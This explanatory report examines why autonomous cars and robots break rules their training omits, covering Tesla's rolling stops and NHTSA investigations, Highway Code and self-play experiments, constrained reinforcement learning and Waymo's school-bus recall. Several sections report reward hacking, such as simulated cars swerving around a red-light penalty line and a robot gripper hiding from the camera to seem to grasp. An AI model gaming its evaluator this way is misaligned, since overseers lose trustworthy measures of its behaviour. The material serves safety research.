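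Engineers could train the network only on drivers who stopped, but in the example this would leave just 5,000 of a million approaches. Many of those drivers may have stopped because other traffic was crossing, so the training data would still include few full stops at empty junctions, where they matter most. Engineers could instead keep all the data and give more weight to the full stops, but each one would have to count about 3,800 times to bring the average down to 0.1 m/s. What the network learned about stop signs would then depend mostly on a few thousand recordings, including any oddities in them.

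### Tesla's programmed rolling stop

Tesla's cars have rolled through stop signs under hand-written rules and, later, under a trained network. Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. In October 2020 Tesla sent a small group of owners a test version with a function called "rolling stop". It later described the function to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in the filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The car could pass through an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) if it met seven conditions:

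- The driver had switched the function on.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop, so the rolling stops were intentional. Tesla's engineers had written a requirement that conflicted with traffic law, and the car followed it.

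Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022, then decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the function with a software update. It knew of no collisions or injuries related to the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). However, Tesla acknowledged in its filing that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

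The problem continued after the earlier recall, and in February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the test software because the software could behave unsafely around intersections. Fortune (2023) lists failure to come to a complete stop among the examples. Tesla had not yet introduced the version that it presented as a trained network.

### The 2023 demonstration of version 12

In August 2023, Musk livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto with version 12 of Tesla's FSD. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports his claim that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had basically none. Musk said Tesla had written no code to make the car stop at a stop sign, because it had used video from customers' cars to train the system to mimic human drivers.

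At one junction the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted stop marking without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, was in the car and said, citing data Tesla had analysed, that only 0.5% of humans actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the stop sign because regulators insisted on it.

If Elluswamy's figure is roughly right, plain imitation would produce a car that rolls through stops, and Tesla would have needed extra training to make it stop fully. Musk did not explain that training, which may have meant adding many examples of full stops. The car still rolled through one junction, but a single roll is weak evidence of a copied habit because the car may have misjudged where the line was. On the same drive it almost ran a red light before Musk intervened, and Kothari describes it as apparently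 confused, so this version also made errors it would not have learned from most human drivers.

The 0.5% figure also calls for caution, because Elluswamy did not say how slow a car must be for Tesla to count it as stopped, or describe the drivers and junctions in the data. It is not comparable with the 90% compliance rate at two German junctions, because that rate included vehicles that never faced a stop sign.

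Programmed and learned behaviour need different repairs. In 2022 Tesla could switch off the function that made its cars roll through stop signs. If a network has learned to do this from its data, there is no such function to disable, so engineers have to change the data or the training, then test whether the car stops and whether it has become worse at anything else.

Reports of rolling stops returned in October 2025, when Tesla revived a faster driving mode called "Mad Max". Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* mentions cars in this mode rolling through stop signs and speeding, and Claims Journal (2025) reported that NHTSA had asked Tesla for information. Tesla chose to offer a faster mode, so imitation of human drivers is unlikely to fully explain how these cars drove.

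### The Highway Code experiment

Outsiders cannot inspect Tesla's training, but Dagda and colleagues, at the University of Surrey and George Washington University, trained their own driving model by imitation, measured how often it broke rules from the UK Highway Code, and then tried to repair the model. It is a vision-language-action model built on Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a general model for images and language. It takes a front-camera image, a description of the car's state and a route instruction such as "turn left", and returns a throttle setting, a steering setting and a written explanation.

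The demonstrations came from about 20,000 images recorded in CARLA, a driving simulator. The driver was a program that followed a planned route, controlled its speed, and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead. The experiment was therefore about imitating an imperfect demonstrator, and it provides no direct evidence about the habits of human drivers.

The researchers encoded three checks:

| Part of the Highway Code | Encoded check |
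|---|---|
| Rule 125, suitable speed | The speed must not exceed the lowest of four limits, set for road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility. |
| Rule 126, following distance | The gap must be at least the normal stopping distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle. |
| Rule H, hierarchy of road users | The car must begin to slow when pedestrians or cyclists have priority in certain situations, such as at a zebra crossing. |

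For example, if the normal stopping distance is 40 metres and the largest factor is 2, for a slippery road, the car must keep 80 metres away. The researchers chose these numerical interpretations themselves.

To check an action, a second image-and-language model, used without further training, turns the camera picture into true-or-false statements such as "the road is wet". A logic program called PyReason works out which rules apply. A simple model of vehicle motion then estimates the car's state a moment after the action, and the evaluator marks each rule as satisfied, violated or inactive.

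After imitation, the driving model passed 92.9% of the checks on about 3,600 images that the researchers had kept out of training. That average hid some very poor results:

| Situation | Compliance after imitation | After the best training on rule feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable speed in clear weather, on wet roads and on bends | 100% | 100% |
| Suitable speed in poor visibility | 98.4% | 100% |
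| Suitable speed on icy roads | 43.6% | 100% |
| Following distance | 75–87% | About 2–4 points higher |
| Giving way to pedestrians, including children | 0% | 100% |
| All checks together | 92.9% | 97.6% |

The model never began to slow when it had to give way to a pedestrian, yet it scored 92.9% overall, presumably because most checks concerned speed and distance. A regulator who saw only the overall score would have missed the most dangerous fault.

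### Training on rule feedback

To repair the model, Dagda and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward that combines the three rules and the demonstrations. For each image, the software samples four actions close to the model's prediction. Each action scores +1 for every applicable rule it satisfies and −1 for every one it violates, and the software averages these scores. It then adds a bonus of up to 0.05 for satisfied rules and subtracts the squared difference between the action and the demonstrator's. Training makes an action more likely if its reward is above the average for the four.

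Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing, giving way is the only applicable rule, and the demonstrator drove on with the throttle at 0.6. Copying the demonstrator scores −1. Reducing the throttle to 0.1 and starting to slow the car scores 1 + 0.05 − 0.5² = 0.80. The reward therefore favours departing from the demonstration where it breaks a rule and staying close to it elsewhere.

The researchers compared three variants of this method, each with three random seeds. The variants ended at 97.3%, 97.4% and 97.6% overall, and these differences are smaller than the variation between seeds. They differed more on giving way, where the best variant reached 100% and the other two 86–90%. Following distance hardly improved under any of them. The researchers attribute this to the need to adjust a safe gap constantly as other vehicles move.

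The same evaluator supplied the training reward and scored the test. If it misses a pedestrian in an image, it gives no penalty in training and records no violation in the test. The rise to 97.6% shows that the model learned to satisfy the evaluator on new images. A fair test of compliance with the Highway Code would need a different evaluator, such as the simulator's own record of where the pedestrians were. The result for icy roads is especially doubtful because the researchers describe collecting data in clear and rainy weather but do not mention ice. The "icy" images may show wet roads that the second model mistook for icy ones.

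The evaluation was also offline. The model predicted actions for stored images, and the software estimated their consequences over a short time, but the model never drove, even in the simulator. The evaluation therefore could not show how the model's errors might build up or whether it would finish a journey. When going straight, the best variant braked in 38.7% of its decisions and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and about 10% for the other two. Frequent braking is an easy way to satisfy three rules that mostly require lower speed. The reward had no separate term for reaching the destination, and such omissions are a general problem in reward design. The researchers plan to test the model while it drives in CARLA.

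### Did the model copy the violations?

Dagda and colleagues attribute the failures on icy roads to the demonstrations, which do not always follow the rules themselves. This is plausible because the demonstrator was a program that reacted to red lights and obstacles but may not have been instructed to slow for ice. However, their results tables include scores only for the trained models, so readers cannot tell how many of the violations could have been copied from the demonstrator.

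Some of the results suggest another explanation, which is that the model broke rules because it imitated the demonstrator poorly. After imitation, its throttle settings differed from the demonstrator's by 47% on average. Rule feedback reduced the difference to 19%, and the model also broke fewer rules. If it had mainly been copying the demonstrator's violations, obeying the rules should have made it less like the demonstrator, at least in the images where those violations occurred. However, the averages cover all the images, so the model may have copied violations in some and imitated poorly in others. An easy way to find out would be to run the evaluator on the demonstrator's own actions.

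The researchers also retrained the model with one rule at a time removed from the reward, and concluded that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour. Their results for giving way only partly support this. Giving-way violations rose from 0% to 6.1% without the giving-way rule, but also to 5.4% without the speed rule and 4.4% without the distance rule. The three rules together seem to have made the car slow down near pedestrians.

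### Traffic violations on US roads

The largest field record of such violations comes from NHTSA's investigation PE25012, which covers all versions of FSD. NHTSA opened it on 7 October 2025, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) estimates that 2,882,566 vehicles are affected. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. The reports are of three main types:

| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash reports from companies | Media reports |
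|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop, or to stay stopped, at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints allege more than one violation, so the rows overlap. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car apparently stopped completely, then entered the junction while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

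By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and 4 media reports, according to its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which also added violations at railway crossings. Complaints had risen from 44 in October. Ott, in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, compares the 62 complaints with October's 58 incidents, but that total included other reports. Publicity about the investigation may account for some of the rise in complaints. Turning these counts into a rate would require the number of miles driven, which NHTSA has asked Tesla to provide.

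NHTSA has not established that imitation caused any of these violations. In its December letter, the agency asked Tesla for the causes and failure mechanisms. The investigation includes older versions of FSD, so some of the incidents may have involved hand-written rules. Imitation is also a less natural explanation here than at stop signs, because most drivers who roll through a stop sign would not pull out against a red light or drive on the wrong side of the road. A network that matched common human behaviour should rarely do either. The cluster at Joppa suggests something particular to that intersection, perhaps the position of its lights or an error in the map.

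Tesla's data could narrow down the cause. For each crash, the letter asks for a timeline of what the system perceived and planned to do, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. If a car registered the red light correctly and still planned to go, engineers could look for similar behaviour in the training data.

NHTSA first asked for the answers by 19 January 2026 but has granted several extensions. In January, Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to Asianet Newsable. These records had matched keyword searches, and many had nothing to do with traffic violations. In March, NHTSA (2026) moved the deadline for Tesla's account of its software changes to 13 April, and in a later memo (NHTSA, 2026) it gave Tesla until 17 April to provide the crash timelines.

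NHTSA upgraded an FSD investigation in March 2026, but that investigation concerns how the cameras perform in poor visibility, and Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) treats it as separate from the traffic-violation investigation. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still listed the traffic-violation investigation and mentioned no upgrade or closure.

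## Why does a system trained by reward break requirements that the reward left out?

Training produces a policy, a learned rule that sets the action of the car or robot based on its state. A car trained purely by reward may roll through stop signs if its reward has no term for stopping, even though it has no recorded drivers whose rolling stops it could copy.

### Expected total reward

At each time step the system takes an action and reaches a new state, and the reward function turns this transition into a number. The total for a whole drive is the return:

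*G* = Σ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

Here, *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action, and *s*ₜ₊₁ is the next state. The return varies from drive to drive because of other traffic and chance, so training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the drives the policy could produce. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. A requirement can influence training only if breaking it changes the return.

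Suppose a warehouse robot can reach a shelf by going around a zone reserved for people or by cutting through it. The robot earns one point for each second saved, and the shortcut saves eight seconds. The engineers add a penalty for entering the zone.

| Penalty for entering | Net reward for the shortcut | Optimal route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Through the zone |
| 5 | 8 − 5 = 3 | Through the zone |
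| 10 | 8 − 10 = −2 | Around the zone |

The written requirement forbids entering the zone, but the reward only subtracts points for it. With a penalty of 5, a half-trained robot may stay out because it has not yet found the shortcut, while a fully trained one drives through every time. A penalty of 10 keeps the trained robot out on trips to this shelf, but not on a longer trip where the shortcut saves 12 seconds. The same arithmetic applies to risk. If the shortcut carries a 5% chance of a collision and the penalty for a collision is 100 points, the expected penalty is again 5, and the optimal policy still takes the shortcut.

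When the reward leaves out a requirement, the robot receives no penalty for breaking it. Whether the robot breaks it then depends on what the reward does include. If the route through the zone were slower, the robot would stay out even without a penalty for entering.

Published driving rewards have contained serious errors in how they weigh progress against collisions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compared two imaginary trips under nine reward functions from the research literature: one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine functions gave the crash a higher score. This can happen when the points for covering half the distance outweigh the penalty for the collision.

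Knox and colleagues then calculated how many kilometres per crash a car must average before each reward function scores driving above staying parked. For all nine functions, that distance was shorter than their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest function would have favoured driving with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. The survey is now old, and one of the functions came from work on a racing game. Still, there is little reason to trust the values in these functions, because all eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the driving looked acceptable.

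If the collision penalty is very large, a car may learn that the best policy is to stay still, because it crashes constantly early in training. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

### The Tartu self-play experiment

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) used self-play to train driving policies without human data, on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes. In self-play, copies of one policy drive all the moving vehicles and learn from meeting each other. Each training episode placed 32 vehicles in a square 200 metres wide, along with parked cars and pedestrians on fixed paths. The main policy, a small Transformer network, trained for 8 to 10 days and gathered 57 years of driving experience.

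The reward had eight terms. Vehicles gained 0.25 points for each waypoint on their route and small amounts for staying near the lane centre, pointing along the road and continuing to move. They lost points for hitting another vehicle, hitting the road border, crossing the line at a red traffic light, and accelerating or braking too hard. No term covered stop lines or giving way to pedestrians.

The researchers also varied the penalties. Each vehicle drew its own collision coefficient at random between 0 and 1, so some received almost no penalty for a crash. In 49% of collisions, one of the vehicles had a coefficient below 0.1. If the draws were independent, only about 19% of vehicle pairs would include such a vehicle, so these vehicles were heavily overrepresented in collisions. Vehicles with very low coefficients for hitting the road border left the road more often, but raising that coefficient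 above 0.25 made no further difference, presumably because hitting the border brings so little benefit that a modest penalty already outweighs it.

The researchers set every coefficient to its maximum for the driving tests, so the violations they found are hard to attribute to careless drivers with low penalties.

#### Stop lines

The researchers left stop lines out of the reward on purpose. Their map did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu, so they treated every line as a give-way line. They wanted a car to stop at a line only if it had to let someone pass.

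The researchers built 63 scenarios in which one car on a main road and another on a side road with a line would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road wrongly gave way to the one on the side road. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scenario. The cars had learned to avoid each other but apparently not to use the line to decide who goes first.

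This arrangement works when the same policy drives both cars, but a human on the main road would expect priority and might not brake. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on combining self-play with a model of human driving, warns that reward-maximising policies may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

Sisask and colleagues also tested the policy in the CARLA simulator, where a stop sign requires a stop, and watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62% of them, no other vehicle was present or the car did not need to interact with one. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation, which would also be wrong at a give-way line. In the first group, the car behaved as the researchers had wanted it to at a give-way line, and this was a violation only because CARLA's rule is stricter.

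#### Pedestrians

In 64 scenarios, a pedestrian waited at the roadside to use a crossing, and the car stopped in 39% of them. The researchers then repeated the scenarios with the pedestrian already walking across. The car stopped before the crossing in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and passed in front in 15%.

Sisask and colleagues count passing behind a pedestrian as yielding, which brings the total to 85%. If the requirement were to stop while anyone is on the crossing, compliance would be 14%. Passing behind avoids a collision without losing much time, so a reward for progress favours it. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths, but a real one might hesitate or step back into the car's way.

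#### Rules that emerged without a reward

Some lawful behaviour appeared without being directly rewarded. In 128 scenarios a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, and in all but one it changed lanes before turning, although for left turns it often did so only one to three seconds before. Cars also got through junctions without crashing and sometimes waited for pedestrians.

These behaviours probably emerged because they help a car avoid crashes and reach its waypoints. A car that turns left across a lane of traffic going straight risks a collision, so the collision penalty partly covers the rule about turning lanes. But a full stop at an empty junction prevents no collision in the simulator and delays the car. Engineers should therefore worry most about requirements that rarely affect the outcome of a simulated drive, such as those that protect people the simulator represents crudely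 or not at all.

#### Red lights

A system can learn to avoid a penalty without obeying the rule that the penalty was meant to enforce. The training software represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and deducted points from a vehicle that touched it. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and estimate that 16% were reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. In these cases, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty. The other 84% arose mostly because CARLA counts a violation if the light changes before the car has fully entered the junction, even if the car has already crossed the line.

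The researchers propose an extra penalty for driving through a red light at a junction. Yielding is harder to reward because they have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded at a line. Maierhofer and colleagues wrote such a check for German junctions, but it needed a priority table and several debatable thresholds.

Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, complicates the explanation because it committed almost no red-light or stop-sign violations on the same benchmarks. Sisask and colleagues believe that its red-light reward was very similar to theirs, but its network was about ten times as large and it trained on CARLA-style maps. They also found conflicting statements in the Gigaflow paper about whether Gigaflow rewarded behaviour at stop lines. The missing reward is a plausible cause of the stop-sign violations in Tartu's policy, but only retraining that policy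 with the term added would confirm it.

*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) describes road tests of a real car controlled by VLM-RL, a driving policy whose fixed reward did not encode the stop-sign rule or pedestrians' right of way. The car kept going at a stop sign without yielding, and in another scenario it approached an obstacle until the safety driver intervened. VLM-RL was the method the researchers were trying to improve on, and these are illustrative cases that do not show how often the failures occurred.

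### Errors in feedback and simulators

Robots have long been able to score well on what engineers measure without doing what the engineers want. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using human judgments in place of a hand-written reward. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, software fitted a reward function to these choices, and the robot trained on that function. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes this to the evaluators' single camera view. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

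*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports a similar error in a robot policy trained inside a learned simulator, a network that predicts what the camera would show after each action. The policy first learned to move in front of a cube, because the simulator predicted the results of such movements badly. The researchers then improved the simulator with runs collected on the real robot and retrained the policy, which produced more precise grasps.

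Learned simulators are particularly vulnerable because they can be wrong about situations missing from their data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a published simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The released recording contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls. A separate network detects when the simulated robot has fallen, but it was trained only on recorded states, never on the simulator's own predictions. If it misses a fall, the policy keeps collecting reward for a movement that would topple the real robot.

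Singh trained policies in different versions of the simulator and tested them in an ordinary physics model. Every simulator he trained from scratch produced policies that made the robot fall or stand still. He also adjusted 18 copies of the released simulator using data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original over one and eight steps, yet 13 produced failing policies. Good average predictions evidently do not guarantee that a simulator is safe to train in, since a policy can take the robot towards the states where predictions are worst.

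One remedy is to subtract points where the simulator is uncertain, using the disagreement between several predictors as the measure of uncertainty. In Singh's tests, this disagreement ranked the errors well but badly understated their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. A penalty based on it may therefore apply in the right places but be far too small. Singh tested only one simulated robot on flat ground, with a physics model he had built himself, so the results may not carry over to other systems.

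Hand-written simulators have gaps too. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a study of a physical robotic fish, suggests that for an unconstrained policy "anything the model cannot penalize is free reward". The researchers built a simple simulator that omits complicated water flows, then restricted the fish to moderate swimming motions for which the simulator was reasonably accurate. They say their experiments do not prove the general claim about unconstrained policies.

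Experiments with planted faults give clearer evidence of cause and effect. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated robot with a faulty sensor that added a bonus to the reward, equal to ten times the contact force, whenever the robot moved fast and hit the ground hard. A standard learning algorithm did worse on the intended task with this bonus than without it. The researchers could measure this drop in performance because they knew the correct reward, but a team facing an unknown sensor fault would not know it.

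### Unsafe success in robot tasks

Even an accurate measure of success can leave out safety. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language-action models that control robots. It applies eight families of safety requirements, written in signal temporal logic, to standard simulated tasks. For example, contact forces must stay below 200 newtons, a carried object must not tilt more than 15 degrees, and objects that are not part of the task must not move more than 5 mm.

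Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but between 18% and 28% of their runs broke at least one requirement. In simulated kitchens, nine policies broke a requirement in 38–56% of the runs counted as successes. A small trial with a physical robot arm also produced successful but unsafe runs. Not all of these policies learned from reward, so the results cannot show that reinforcement learning caused the violations. They do show violations that a reward for task success alone would not penalise. The severity of the violations is also debatable, since nudging a salt shaker by 6 mm breaks a requirement but seldom harms anyone.

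Simulator faults can distort such counts. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a case in which a robot placed a can correctly, but the can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s in one physics step, though the robot wasn't touching it. The benchmark counted this as a policy failure. Before retraining a robot to prevent a violation, engineers should check that the violation could happen outside the simulator.

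### Constrained reinforcement learning

Engineers can keep safety out of the reward and give it a limit of its own. They define a cost that counts violations, and training then solves

maximise *J*ᵣ(π) subject to *J*꜀(π) ≤ *d*

where *J*ᵣ is the expected total reward of policy π, *J*꜀ is its expected total cost, and *d* is the limit. The engineers no longer have to decide how many seconds a violation is worth. They decide how many violations to tolerate on average.

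The usual method introduces a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable price. Training looks for the policy that maximises, and the λ ≥ 0 that minimises,

*J*ᵣ(π) − λ(*J*꜀(π) − *d*)

It repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average reward and cost.
2. Adjust the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Raise λ if the average cost is above *d*, and lower it, but never below zero, if the cost is below *d*.

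For the warehouse robot, suppose each entry into the zone has a cost of 1 and the limit *d* is 0.1. If λ starts at 5, the shortcut is still worth 3 points more than going around, so the robot always takes it. The average cost is then 1, which is above the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 8, the robot goes around, the cost drops to zero and λ falls. The balance point is 8, where the two routes are worth the same, and the best policy within the limit takes the shortcut on one trip in ten.

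#### The SafeVLA experiment

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a simulated household robot with an arm. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Costs covered five kinds of hazard: getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that had left the camera's view, damaging fragile items, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment. In an example on the project page, a robot sent to fetch a checkerboard ran into a pitchfork and dragged it along as the tines lurched forward.

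The researchers took a model trained by imitation and trained it further with reinforcement learning. They compared their constrained method with FLaRe, which rewards only task performance, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts the safety costs from the reward. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the average safety cost per run.

| Task | Task reward only | Costs subtracted from reward | Constrained training |
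|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%; 12.36 | 75.0%; 4.76 | 86.5%; 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%; 7.08 | 91.8%; 7.50 | 92.8%; 0.37 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%; 43.36 | 45.0%; 18.19 | 63.7%; 8.08 |

Constrained training had the lowest cost and the highest success rate of the three on every task. Zhang and colleagues report an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe, which matches the fall in total cost across the tasks. Most of that total comes from the hardest task, where the constrained robot still incurred about eight points of cost per run.

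On the hardest task, the imitation-trained starting model succeeded only 14% of the time, with an average cost of 13.97. FLaRe raised success to 60.5% and cost to 43.36. Rewarding success alone therefore coincided with about three times as much unsafe behaviour, perhaps partly because a more capable robot handles more objects. On the other two tasks, FLaRe's cost was slightly lower than the starting model's, so training without a safety term does not always make a robot more dangerous.

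Subtracting the costs from the reward did not improve performance on picking up objects and lowered success on the other two tasks. In a further comparison, constrained training achieved higher success than any fixed penalty that kept within the same cost limit. An ideal fixed penalty should come close to the constrained result, since λ is itself a penalty. In practice, constrained training helps because it searches for the right penalty, so engineers do not have to guess it.

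The robot also has to encounter the hazards in training. When the researchers trained it in simple one-room scenes without the five kinds of hazard, its average cost for finding an object was 5.01 instead of 1.85. The cost function was the same, but the robot had encountered too few situations where the function applied.

All of these figures come from simulation. Zhang and colleagues also ran a policy on a physical two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles effectively, but they give no violation counts for it.

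#### What a limit on average cost permits

The limit *d* applies to an average, so it does not forbid any particular violation. The warehouse robot that enters the zone on one trip in ten satisfies its constraint, even though a person may be standing there on that trip. An average cost of 0.1 could also come from one disastrous run in a hundred with a cost of 10.

The average cost does put some limit on how often violations happen. If every violation adds at least 1 to a run's cost, the share of runs with any violation cannot exceed the average. The constrained robot averaged 0.37 when picking up objects, so at most 37% of those test runs contained a violation. It averaged 1.85 when finding an object, so every one of those runs could have contained a violation.

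Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20% of FLaRe's cost, which is about 2.3 points per run for finding an object. A robot could commit two violations on every run and still comply. A single accident can also count as several violations, because a robot that keeps pushing against a door frame can add a point at each step. In practice, constrained training reduced the average and also the worst cases, although the constraint did not require the latter. Zhang and colleagues report that it eliminated the runs with a cost above 10.

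Setting *d* to zero would rule out violations only in theory. Costs cannot be negative, so their average is zero only if violations practically never occur. But the software estimates that average from a finite number of runs, and a violation that happens once in a million runs may not appear in any of them. λ would also keep rising with every violation found, which could push the robot towards doing nothing. Even if the robot meets the limit in training, it may exceed it in situations it did not train in. When the researchers changed the colours in the simulated homes, the cost of the hardest task rose from about 9 to 15.3.

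Training under a constraint can also involve many violations of it, because the robot has to try unsafe actions to learn their consequences. *SafeDojo* (2026) lets the robot make these mistakes in a learned video simulator that predicts collisions. However, the policy may then exploit the simulator's errors, as the policy with the cube did.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) replaces the average with an estimate of which states still allow the robot to stay safe. Training maximises reward within those states and teaches the robot to recover near their boundary. Across five benchmarks, this reduced safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. Some violations remained, and the safe region is itself a learned estimate. These limits support the case *VLSA* (2025) makes for using a shield to enforce hard constraints while the robot operates. ShieldVLA's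 estimate also depends on another AI model's safety scores for camera images, so a robot could learn to earn good scores by hiding a hazard from the camera, much as the gripper in 2017 hid its empty grasp.

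## What happens when two requirements conflict with each other?

A car can also break a sound requirement because it is meeting another one. Somebody has to decide which requirement matters more before a penalty or a cost limit can settle such a case. The best-documented example comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In 2025, some of its cars drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

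### The duty to stay stopped

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign when they stop for children. All 50 states require other vehicles to stop, CBS News reported, citing NHTSA. In Texas, they must stop and remain stopped, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The requirement to remain stopped matters here because some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for the bus and then moved off too early.

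Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives a reason why a car waiting for a school bus could drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The company had designed its driving system to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While the car waited, the system could determine that it might be in the way of the school bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path.

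Both requirements are reasonable and should seldom conflict, because a bus with its stop arm out has stopped on purpose, and a car waiting for it does not normally delay it. Earlier versions of Waymo's software had the same priority-vehicle features but did not behave this way. The behaviour appeared with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, the system sometimes classified a waiting car as impeding the bus.

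Two faults therefore seem to have combined: the system wrongly predicted that the bus would move, and it prioritised moving out of the way over staying still for a bus with active signals. Neither fault would have done harm alone, because the priority mattered only when the wrong prediction created a conflict between the two requirements. Waymo says its new software corrects the priority. The report mentions other enhancements to behaviour around school buses, but it doesn't say whether Waymo also corrected the predictions.

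Public documents do not show how much of this decision was learned. The recall report leaves the field for the cause of the defect blank. Waymo writes that the system "determined" and "reasoned", which could describe a trained network, hand-written rules or a mixture. Learned components are well suited to predicting what other road users will do, but the report does not say that Waymo used one. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo to explain how the system made its decisions in each possible violation and to give its criteria for driving on despite a stopped bus. NHTSA does not appear to have published the answers.

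### From the first reports to the recall

NHTSA opened its investigation after a television station showed a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car approached from a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and drove down the whole left side past the extended stop arm.

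According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said at the time that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible. That could explain why the car set off, but not why it continued past the stop arm, which should have come into view as the car rounded the bus. Waymo's recall report dates the first known case of the recalled behaviour to 22 September 2025, the day of the Atlanta incident. It describes a car that slowed to 5 mph and then went on, but does not name the city. If this was the Atlanta car, Waymo attributed the incident first to an obstructed view and later to the priority-vehicle features. Both may have contributed.

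| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release in which the behaviour first appeared |
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September 2025 | Atlanta incident, and the first event that Waymo later linked to the behaviour |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens investigation PE25013 |
| 30 October 2025 | A Waymo safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
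| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files recall 25E084 |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Further incidents in Austin |
| 25 March 2026 | Another incident in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006 |

Most of the known cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses come from Austin, Texas, where cameras on the buses record passing cars. The school district had documented 19 by early December. In one, the car drove past "only moments after a student crossed in front", while the student was still in the road, according to the district's letter quoted in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Atlanta schools recorded six more.

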